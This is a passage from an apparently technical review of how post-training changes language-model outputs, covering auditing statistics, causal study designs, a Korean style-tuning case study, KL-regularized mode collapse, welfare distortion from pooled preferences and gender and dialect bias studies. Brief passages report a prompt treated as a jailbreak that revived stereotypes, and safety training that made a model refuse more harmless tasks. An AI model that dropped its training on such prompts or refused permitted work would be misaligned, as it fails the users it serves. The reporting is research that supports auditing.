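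The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, equivalent to having a ninth of the apparent sample. The usual correction becomes unreliable when there are few templates, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against using standard confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Small tests can still detect large effects. With 60 responses per group, Kashif and colleagues found a ratio of 2.15 with an interval from 1.5 to 3.3, which is wide but well above 1.

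The interval also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed list of questions from its performance on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider, so two models can differ clearly on the list but not on the population. An auditor needs the wider interval to claim that a model stereotypes nurses in general, rather than just on the 50 prompts tested.

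Random error also inflates measured distances when the true distance is small. If a model picks integers from 0 to 10 uniformly at random, two batches of 100 picks will differ by a total variation of about 0.18 on average, even though the model hasn't changed. With 10,000 picks per batch, this falls to about 0.02. Comparing two batches from the base model gives a floor that any reported shift has to exceed.

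### Tracing the shift to its cause

Researchers use four designs to find out where a shift comes from. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What stays the same | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare different companies' products | Only the test | The products behave differently |
| Compare a base model with its chat version | Pretraining | Post-training as a whole changed the outputs |
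| Compare the checkpoints released after each stage | Pretraining and all earlier stages | The stage at which the change appeared |
| Retrain with one ingredient changed | Everything except that ingredient and chance | That ingredient caused the change in that recipe |

Two companies' products differ in their pretraining data, size, post-training and system prompts, so a difference in their outputs can't be attributed to safety training. Jeong and colleagues tested 30 models from four families and use causal language only when comparing versions of the same model.

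Comparing a base model with its chat version removes most of these differences, provided the base model hasn't already been trained on instructions. Bladon and Bent studied political leanings in seven such pairs. The base version of GLM 4 behaved unlike the other six base models, and they couldn't rule out that its developer had already trained it on instructions. This comparison also can't separate the effect of instruction data from that of additional training in general. Jang and colleagues addressed this by adding a third model. They asked models to pick answers at stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the total variation distance from the target. Qwen2.5 scored 0.20 as a base model and 0.54 after instruction tuning. The third model, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, scored 0.17, so additional training alone did not cause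 the increase.

Comparing checkpoints can narrow down when the shift happened. For OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the same distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. These increases don't isolate the effect of each stage, because each stage started from a model that the previous one had already changed. Preference training applied directly to the base model might have had a different effect. Jang and colleagues describe the stages as "cumulative rather than factorial" for this reason. The Olmo 3 checkpoints have a further complication, since the Instruct line starts from a Think checkpoint rather than the base model.

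Only retraining can isolate the effect of a single part of the training process. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This suggests that pretraining mattered more, although the large differences between OLMo and T5 would tend to make pretraining look important. A smaller check with Llama 2 and Mistral gave similar results.

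The stronger designs are harder for an auditor to use because they require more access. Few developers release every checkpoint, and retraining requires the data, the recipe and enough computing power to train the model several times.

### A controlled change in a Korean model

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, which tends to write long answers full of bullet points, to write short conversational ones in Korean. The training used 519 prompts and did not target bias. To check for unintended effects, Han then tested the model on 8,139 ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, the Korean counterpart of BBQ, where the correct answer is "unknown". The original model gave some other answer to 18.6% of them.

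To test whether the new style mattered or any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Han trained further versions with the same prompts and recipe, changing only the answers the model learned to imitate. The table shows the change in the share of ambiguous questions answered, in percentage points, for three training runs of each version.

| Answers used for training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
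|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original answers cut to the shorter length | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, but keeping hedges and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

Training on the short style made the model answer more of the questions it should have left open, while training on the original answers made it answer fewer, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the increase. The two means differ by 2.34 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.6 after allowing for repeated templates. The evidence for each run is weaker, since two of the three short-style runs are not clearly different from the original model. With only three runs per version, an exact permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even when the two groups separate completely, as they do here.

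The experiment did not establish which feature of the short answers was responsible. Shortening the original answers also removed most of their clarifying questions, so length and content changed together. Han built the fourth version to separate the two effects, but its three runs differ too much to do so. An auditor who saw only one of those runs could have reported a clear rise or a clear fall, depending on the run.

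Han also separates how often the model answers from what it answers. If A is the share of questions answered, L the stereotypical share of those answers and S = A × L the stereotypical share of all questions, then the change in S is

ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL

where 0 marks the value before training and 1 the value after. In the earlier example, this gives 0.70 × (−0.40) + 0.60 × 0 = −0.28, so refusals account for the whole reduction. Across 17 comparisons in Han's study, the part due to the answer rate ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the other part never exceeded 0.45. The equation is true by definition, but nothing in it required the change to fall so heavily on one side. Han doesn't conclude that the model's preferences stayed the same, because each version answered a different set of questions.

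Measuring only the stereotypical share among answers can make a large improvement look like a deterioration, as a later stage of safety training shows. After preference training on 2,757 pairs, the model gave stereotypical answers to 6.7% of the ambiguous questions, down from 17.2%. Yet among answers other than "unknown", the stereotypical share rose from 86% to 93%. This happened because the training turned a larger proportion of anti-stereotypical answers into "unknown" (168 of 223) than stereotypical ones (827 of 1,397). It created only 11 new stereotypical answers where the model had previously abstained. On unrelated prompts, the same stage had the unintended effect of raising the share of responses containing stray non-Korean text from 4.9% to 20.7%, mainly because of fragments of Chinese.

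The short style also affected financial advice. Han measured how often the model volunteered standard investment warnings, such as that customers can lose their principal. The rate fell from 27.6% to 6.1%. When Han told both versions how long their answers should be, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percentage points at 400 characters or more and was no longer detectable at 200 or fewer. Brevity alone can therefore explain most of the drop. This result is less certain than the one on bias because Han did not record proof of which model produced each set of answers.

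All these results come from one base model, and the bias results come from one Korean benchmark. Han tried to repeat the bias analysis in English, but the model answered too few of the ambiguous questions for the test to detect a difference of realistic size.

### Differences that can pass for a training effect

Even comparing two versions of the same model can go wrong if researchers test them differently. The most common difference is the chat template, the fixed text that software adds around a user's message to mark whose turn it is. Base models haven't learned this format, and in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of a small Qwen model produced gibberish when its prompts included it. Researchers therefore often use a plain prompt for the base model and a template for the chat model, so both the prompt and the weights differ.

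The template can itself have a large effect. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared fourteen models' metaphors about time. Most metaphors written with the template described a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also wrote about mirrors, currencies and shadows. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), adding the template changed the size of the difference between base and tuned models but not its direction.

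One solution is to test the chat model with and without its template, as *As a Language Model* (2026) does to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends omitting the template when comparing chat models with base models. This isolates the effect of the weights, but users encounter the model with its template, so an auditor has reason to report both results.

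Jang and colleagues held the prompt constant in another way. They calculated the difference between the base and tuned weights, added different fractions of it to the base model, and gave every resulting model the same plain prompt. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the target rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it. The tuned model had scored 0.540 with the chat template, so roughly three-quarters of the increase remained when the prompt stayed the same.

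Option order can also distort the results of multiple-choice tests. A base model that doesn't follow the question may favor the first option. If the stereotypical answer always comes first, the model will look heavily biased, and fine-tuning that trains it to respond to the content of the options will seem to remove the bias. Bladon and Bent reversed the order of the countries and averaged the two results, which cancels the preference for a position. But a neutral average can mean either that the model has no preference between the countries or that the question failed to bring one out, and they accept that their test can't rule out the second explanation.

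Option order affects tuned models too. Han's safety-trained model abstained on 92.6% of questions when "unknown" came first and on about 95% when it came second or third. Han had set a pass mark of 93% in advance, and the model met it under two of ten equally reasonable ways of ordering the options.

No choice of temperature is neutral when comparing versions of a model. The developers of Olmo 3 recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues ran every version at 0.6 to keep the comparison equal. Using the same temperature throughout shows what changed in the weights. If each version runs at its recommended temperature instead, the comparison shows what changed for users, but part of the difference may come from the temperature alone.

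How a company runs a model can affect its outputs as much as training does. When Han stored one set of weights in a more compressed number format, the share of ambiguous questions answered rose by 3.1 points, more than in any of the short-style training runs. Someone testing a model over the internet usually can't see which format the company uses or whether it has changed since the last test.

The hardest confound in studying safety training is the data mixture. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained a Qwen model on harmful requests to refuse and harmless requests to carry out, then removed one group at a time. The model lost most of its tendency to refuse without the harmful requests. When the harmless ones were removed instead, it refused more harmless tasks, and its score on them fell from 64% to about 35%. The effect of the same refusal examples therefore depended on the other training data, so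 a developer who reports the effect of "adding safety data" also has to report what else was in the mix and in what proportion.

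## Why preference training moves the distribution

If preference training worked perfectly, a short formula would give the new probability of every answer. Real training only approximates this result, but the formula explains how preference training can leave a bias unchanged and how it can make answers less varied even when nobody asked for less variety.

### The formula for the new probabilities

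Let p(y) be the probability of a whole answer y before preference training, q(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the distribution q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ q(y) r(y) − λ Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one. It penalizes moving away from the starting point, and the developer sets its weight, λ. Many papers call this weight β, but β usually stands for a different quantity in the theory of pooled preferences.

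Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the solution. Define a target distribution

p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ ln Z minus λ times the KL divergence from q to p*. The first part doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible q is p* itself.

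In other words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

q(a) / q(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / λ)

The new ratio depends only on the old ratio, the difference in reward and the penalty weight. DPO, which does not train a separate reward model, has the same optimum in theory.

### What happens to an existing bias

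Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and both receive the same reward. The exponential then equals 1, and the split stays at 80/20 whatever the penalty weight λ. The split becomes even if B's reward exceeds A's by λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ. A gap twice that size would reverse the split to 20/80.

The same arithmetic applies to the nurse stories, where the base model wrote "she" 90% of the time. If the reward does not depend on the pronoun or on anything related to it, the share of "she" stays at 90%. A reward gap of 0.20λ in favor of "he" would lower it to the workforce figure of 88%, a gap of 2.20λ would produce an even split, and a gap of 4.39λ would lower it to 10%.

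The result therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with gender. With a reward gap of 0.22, a penalty weight of 0.1 produces an even split, and a weight of 0.05 produces 10%. Even careful raters can't prevent this, because they compare two stories at a time and can't see how often the model writes each pronoun overall.

The share of "she" can also move away from 90% when raters are indifferent to the pronoun. Suppose they care only about warmth, and a warm story gets a reward 2λ higher than a cool one. If 60% of the "she" stories are warm but only 30% of the "he" stories are, the share of "she" rises to about 94%. The rise happens because warmth is more common in the "she" stories, so an auditor who finds such a shift can't conclude that the raters held a view about nurses.

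### When raters prefer typical text

Raters may also reward an answer for being typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to research in psychology, which has found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a stand-in for how typical a text is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. The reward then becomes

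r(y) = true quality + α ln p(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. If several answers are equally good, putting this reward into the formula gives them new probabilities proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/λ)

With α equal to λ, the exponent is 2. If three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, squaring them gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have the same effect on these three, but training builds the change into the model. A preference for typical text can also strengthen a stereotype. If it applied to the pronouns in the nurse stories at this strength, a 90% share of "she" would become about 99%.

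*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating, and checks whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

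This is good evidence that typical text is preferred more often, but weaker evidence of a bias toward it. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and the clearer one may also be more typical. Another check in the same paper has a worse version of this problem, because it doesn't match the answers for quality at all. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. The range was lowest, at 52% to 56%, for a set of summaries that people had judged, and was 58% to 60% for a set that GPT-4 had judged. Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't obviously remove the tendency.

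The estimates of α also don't show how much narrowing to expect. The test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an α of 0.57 per token gives an exponent of about 1.06 at a penalty weight of 0.05 and about 3.9 at a weight of 0.001. The same raters could therefore have almost no effect on variety in one training run and a large effect in another with a lower penalty weight.

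Collecting more comparisons would not help, since a larger sample only measures the raters' tastes more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data and finds that supervised fine-tuning, unlike preference training, does not inherently push outputs in one direction. It can leave answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

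### Narrowing by design

Typicality bias would narrow a model's answers through a flaw in the data. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that perfect data would not prevent narrowing, because the training objective often has a narrow solution. They count a solution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they give two reasons why the usual settings don't produce one.

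When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. The table shows this for two answers that were equally likely before training and whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| Penalty weight λ | Odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer | Probability of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
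| 0.001 | About 10^43 to 1 | About 4 × 10^−44 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight. At that weight, a difference in reward too small for any user to notice determines which answer the model gives.

The other reason applies when good answers have equal rewards, as they usually do in mathematics, where every correct answer scores 1. The formula then preserves the ratio of their probabilities. If one correct method was a hundred times as likely as another before training, it remains a hundred times as likely afterward, and weakening the penalty doesn't change this.

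When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, the penalty weight determines which one the model favors. In one of the paper's examples, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the second has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at a weight of 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. At higher weights, the model favors the first answer, which was more likely at the start. At lower weights, it favors the second, which has the higher reward. It gives both a substantial share of the probability only when the weight is close to 0.13.

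### Why a possible answer may never appear

The standard argument against collapse is that a KL penalty keeps every answer possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too. It concludes that the model can't collapse to one answer or a small set of them.

Both arguments start from the same formula, and both results are correct. An exponential is never zero, so training can't reduce a positive probability to exactly zero. The last row of the table meets this guarantee with a probability of 4 × 10^−44, but an answer that rare would not appear in any test. The proof rules out collapse in the strict sense of a zero probability, but the range of answers that users actually see can still narrow.

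Real models can come close to this extreme. When Jang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the scores of the top option and its rival exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1, so an auditor can't count on a higher temperature to reveal the missing options.

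### When real training misses the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result the formula does not fully explain. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Because the rewards were equal, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same. Instead, across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model writing only one of the numbers, in most cases 1, which the starting model had favored.

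Dymetman's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards offers an explanation. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the starting model with the wrong answers filtered out, which keeps all the variety among the correct ones. But a real network can't represent every distribution exactly, so training arrives at an approximation. When the penalty is weak, an approximation with a slightly higher share of correct answers scores better than one with much more variety.

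One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. The starting model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so filtering out the wrong ones would raise these to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can reach only two distributions. The first is close to this filtered distribution and is correct 93% of the time. The second gives 88% of its probability to a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. The objective favors the second distribution when λ is below about 0.064.

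*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. It similarly concludes that the KL penalty only pushes against that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

If the reward causes the problem, changing the reward should help. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of each good but unlikely answer by λ times the log of the ratio of the most likely good answer's probability to its own. For an 80/20 split, this gives the λ ln 4 that makes both answers equally likely. In the task with 1s and 2s, many training runs then produced models that gave both numbers about equally often. In open-ended chat, the number of distinct answers went up, but the answers were still closer in meaning than those of the starting model.

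Other researchers focus more on the direction of the KL divergence. Training usually minimizes reverse KL, the divergence from the model to the target, which heavily penalizes answers that the target excludes but puts a smaller penalty on missing some that the target includes. Forward KL, the divergence from the target to the model, penalizes missing answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes narrowing to reverse KL and adds a term that pulls the model toward a more diverse target within each group of sampled answers. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also conclude that the right divergence helps preserve diversity.

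GX-Chen and colleagues respond that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target with either direction of KL. They add that using forward KL as the penalty changes the target, and the new target can be just as narrow. Two answers with equal rewards still keep their old probability ratio. The positions are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the ideal solution, while Dymetman's example shows how the direction can matter for a network that can't reach it.

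Reverse KL can also protect variety. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) studied a simplified model with one old behavior and one new one. Supervised training on new data alone (which corresponds to forward KL) eliminated the old behavior, while reverse KL kept it as long as the target included it. An auditor who knows only which divergence a developer used therefore can't predict whether the answers will narrow.

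### One reward for users who disagree

All of this takes the reward as given, but a reward model has to learn it from people who want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average user satisfaction. They measure the reduction as welfare distortion, an idea from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Welfare distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 2 means that some group would get only half the average satisfaction it could have had. This ratio compares levels of satisfaction and doesn't measure how far one output distribution is from another.

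In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every answer. A user who compares answers x and y prefers x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the user's utility. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of most reward models. Its temperature β measures how closely choices follow utilities. Unlike with the sampling temperature, a higher value means less randomness. At β = 5, a user who gets 1 from x and 0 from y chooses x 99.3% of the time. If x is worth only 0.2, the figure is 73.1%.

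The theorem depends on the difference between those two percentages. The first user cares five times as much as the second, but the first user's percentage is only about twice as far from 50%. Comparisons therefore understate strong preferences relative to weak ones. When a developer pools the comparisons, a majority with mild preferences can cancel out a minority that cares much more.

For example, suppose 32% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 68% get 0.2 from every answer except A, which gives them nothing. At β = 5, every answer, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The pooled data therefore show almost no preference between answers, even though A gives users an average utility of 0.32 and each of the others gives 0.14.

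Since every answer has the same record, no method can tell which one is A. With many possible answers, it will almost always pick one of the others, and users will get less than half of what they could have had. As the majority's preference becomes weaker and the minority becomes correspondingly smaller, the ratio approaches

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 at β = 5. The proof already assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more would not lower the bound.

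The bound assumes that each user makes only one comparison. If users make several, a method could in principle use patterns in each person's choices to identify A. Even then, the bound holds for methods that give little or no probability to an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. These methods include standard preference training and most voting rules that people consider reasonable.

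### Why standard preference training has worse bounds

Standard preference training fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons, as though one typical user had made them all. In the simplest version of the theory, which has no KL limit, this ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, a method known in voting theory as the Borda rule. At β = 5, the rule's welfare distortion is above 2.53 and at most 6.42.

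A limit on the KL divergence can make things much worse. Consider three answers at β = 5:

| Answer | Utility for 97.5% of users | Utility for 2.5% of users | Average utility | Win rate against the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |
| Passable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.00% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.14% |

These figures are invented to illustrate Gölz and colleagues' construction. Suppose almost every comparison includes the popular answer. The niche answer then gets a slightly higher reward than the passable one, because its few supporters make it win slightly more often against the popular answer. The passable answer would beat the niche one 71% of the time in a direct comparison, but the data contain too few of those comparisons to change this ranking.

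Suppose the starting model splits its answers between passable and niche and almost never gives the popular one. The KL limit prevents training from making the popular answer likely, so training moves the probability to the niche answer. Users get an average of 0.025 when they could have had 0.195, a ratio of almost 8. The worst ratio for this type of example grows exponentially with β and reaches about 640 at β = 10.

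The example is extreme because the popular answer has a much higher reward than either of the others. For training to favor the niche answer by 99 to 1, the popular answer would have to start with a probability below roughly 10^−150. Otherwise, training would shift the model toward the popular answer despite the penalty. The example also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether standard training can perform this badly when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

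The paper also proves that the distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. This could affect public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting the same kind of reward to users' votes between pairs of answers. Because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, the choice of pairs could affect which model ranks first. An auditor should not treat a leaderboard position as a measure of average user satisfaction.

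### What Nash learning does differently

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets up a game between two players instead of giving each answer a single score. Each player chooses a distribution of answers within the KL limit and wins when users prefer its answer to the other player's. The method returns an equilibrium strategy, which no other allowed distribution can beat more than half the time on average.

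The guarantee follows from this property because the equilibrium strategy must win at least half of its comparisons against the distribution with the highest average utility. The Bradley–Terry curve has a maximum slope of 0.25 per unit of β times the utility gap. At β = 5, its average slope from no gap to the largest possible gap is 0.0987. Even if every comparison understated the users' preferences as much as the curve allows, the best distribution could have at most 0.25 / 0.0987, or 2.53, times the average utility of the equilibrium.

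| Method | Welfare distortion at β = 5, no KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Standard preference training, including DPO | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | Grows exponentially with β; no upper limit if the answers in a pair are not independent |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee possible under these assumptions, whatever the starting model, the KL limit or the choice of pairs. In the three-answer example, it would favor the passable answer over the niche one.

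### What the bound means for deployed models

The welfare distortion of 2.53 is for the least favorable group of users that the theory allows. Gölz and colleagues did not measure the utilities of any actual group, so the figure doesn't mean that users of a real model get 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. If users mostly agree, standard preference training may come close to the best achievable average. Nash learning's better guarantee also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular model would improve if its developer switched methods.

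The number also depends on β, which nobody can observe directly. Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing β based on how often a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best. If that happens 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound for Nash learning is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

The theory covers one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. It also assumes that the comparisons come from the users whose satisfaction matters, which may not be true when a language model or an existing reward model supplies them. To estimate the actual loss, an auditor would need users to rate how much they value different answers, because choices between two answers don't fully reveal how strongly people feel.

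A perfect score on this measure would not show that a model is fair. If 60% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other 40% get the reverse, a model that always gives answer A achieves the highest possible average utility. Its welfare distortion is therefore 1, the perfect score, even though 40% of its users get no utility.

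## Evidence on stereotypes and unequal treatment of groups

The formula for preference training allows a stereotype to weaken, stay the same or strengthen. Researchers who tested models before and after further training have found all three outcomes, depending on the group and the kind of text the model had to write.

Some studies also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally while processing text. Group associations that researchers can read from these activations are called encoded bias, whether or not they appear in the model's answers. Expressed bias is the bias visible in what the model writes. A model can express less bias after training and still encode it.

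### Training against gender bias

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured both expressed and encoded bias with the same prompts. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, each on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. Because these models had already gone through post-training, the results show the effect of additional fine-tuning against gender bias, not of post-training as a whole.

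The test prompts gave no clue about gender, as in "My friend is a nurse". For each of 14 occupations, a model wrote 60 short continuations, and a larger model labeled the person in each one as female, male or neutral. The score for an occupation is

bias = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

where F, M and N are the numbers of female, male and neutral continuations. A score of 1 means that all were female, and −1 that all were male. In Llama, fine-tuning moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. Scores for prompts about diseases, which served as a control, hardly changed.

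Some of the improvement came from the tuned models writing more gender-neutral continuations, which move the score toward zero just as a more even mix of women and men does. For 60 continuations about electricians, a score of −0.17 could mean 25 women and 35 men, or it could mean no women, 50 people of unstated gender and 10 men, so that every electrician whose gender is stated is still a man.

To measure encoded bias, Bouchouchi and colleagues used pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" to find the direction in the activations that separates them, then calculated how far each occupation lay along that direction. Before fine-tuning, nurses and librarians lay toward the female end, and electricians and programmers toward the male end. Fine-tuning brought the occupations somewhat closer together, but they remained further apart than chance would explain, and their order stayed much the same.

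The researchers then removed the gender direction from the activations while the model wrote. They measured the effect with a polarization score, which is near 0 when a model treats all occupations alike and rises as it portrays some as female and others as male. In Llama before fine-tuning, removing the direction cut polarization from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as fine-tuning brought it. Gendered writing therefore depends on this direction. The result is weaker evidence about stereotypes in particular, because the direction probably also carries other information about gender, and removing it would make any gendered text less likely.

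The stereotypes also came back when the prompt asked for them. Polarization in the tuned model rose to 0.39 when the prompt included an instruction to describe the person as people would have spoken in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time. This shows that the model retained the stereotypes, but not that it would apply them unasked. Bouchouchi and colleagues treat the prompt as a jailbreak, meaning one that gets around a model's training, but the model's output was what the prompt requested.

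Results on ordinary writing tasks matter more to users than results on short completions. Fine-tuning cut polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 when Llama wrote short reading exercises for English learners, but it did not reduce the bias when Llama wrote bedtime stories about the same occupations. An auditor who relied on the short completions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about stories featuring nurses.

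Training aimed at a specific bias can still work better than general safety training. *GenderAlign* (2024) compares three versions of Llama 2 13B: the base model, one tuned on general harmlessness data and one tuned on a dataset about gender bias. Human raters gave them average scores of 1.64, 2.01 and 2.35, where higher is better. On BBQ, the benchmark of questions about social groups, the version tuned on gender bias was both less biased and more accurate than the other two. Results were more mixed for the 7-billion-parameter models, where the version tuned on harmlessness data was more accurate on BBQ but also more biased. Bouchouchi and colleagues included the same gender dataset in their training mix, so a model can do well on BBQ without improving in stories.

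Refusals alone can improve a bias score, so it helps to also test for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) ran both tests as safety checks on versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to play economic games. Such checks make sense even when the training has nothing to do with social groups, as the unintended effects of the Korean style training showed.

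### Spillover from one group to another

Training a model against one bias can change how it treats groups that the training never mentioned, an effect known as spillover. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) looked for this effect in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* by training three chat models on only the gender questions in BBQ. They used DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, with 7,694 pairs made from 3,847 questions. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and every question in BBQ's other categories.

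Half of BBQ's questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown", and the other half do. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Gender, answer missing | Race, answer missing | Physical appearance, answer missing | Physical appearance, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +10.8 | +6.6 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +19.8 | +11.6 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
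| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.6 | +1.5 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Accuracy rose in every category for every model when questions with and without an answer in the text were scored together, but these combined scores hide some losses. All three models became worse at leaving questions about physical appearance open when the text did not give the answer, though they became better at answering them when it did. Llama also lost 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability when the answer was missing. Those losses were less consistent across models, since the other two gained on disability.

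The study measures accuracy, which can fall without bias increasing, because a wrong answer to one of these questions can either follow the stereotype or contradict it. If the new errors split evenly between the two, the models would have become too ready to answer but no more biased against anyone. Reporting the share of errors that follow the stereotype would show whether bias had also increased.

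It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the gender content. The training and test questions shared a format, and Paraschou and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate learning about fairness from learning that format. Training another version on unrelated questions in the same format would have helped separate the two. The Qwen results also contain some errors, including an impossible p-value of 1.611. However, the figures for physical appearance agree with the model's overall scores, so those errors don't undermine the main finding.

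### Dialect and named groups

A user can reveal their social group without naming it, for example by writing in a dialect. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference training changes how models judge speakers of African American English. It used a method from the study of language attitudes, in which people hear the same content in two accents and then rate the speakers. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for language models in 2024. Researchers give the model the same tweet in African American English and in Standard American English, and after each version they record the probability that the model describes the speaker with a given trait, such as "brilliant".

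The score for a trait is the average, over many tweets, of

ln(P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English))

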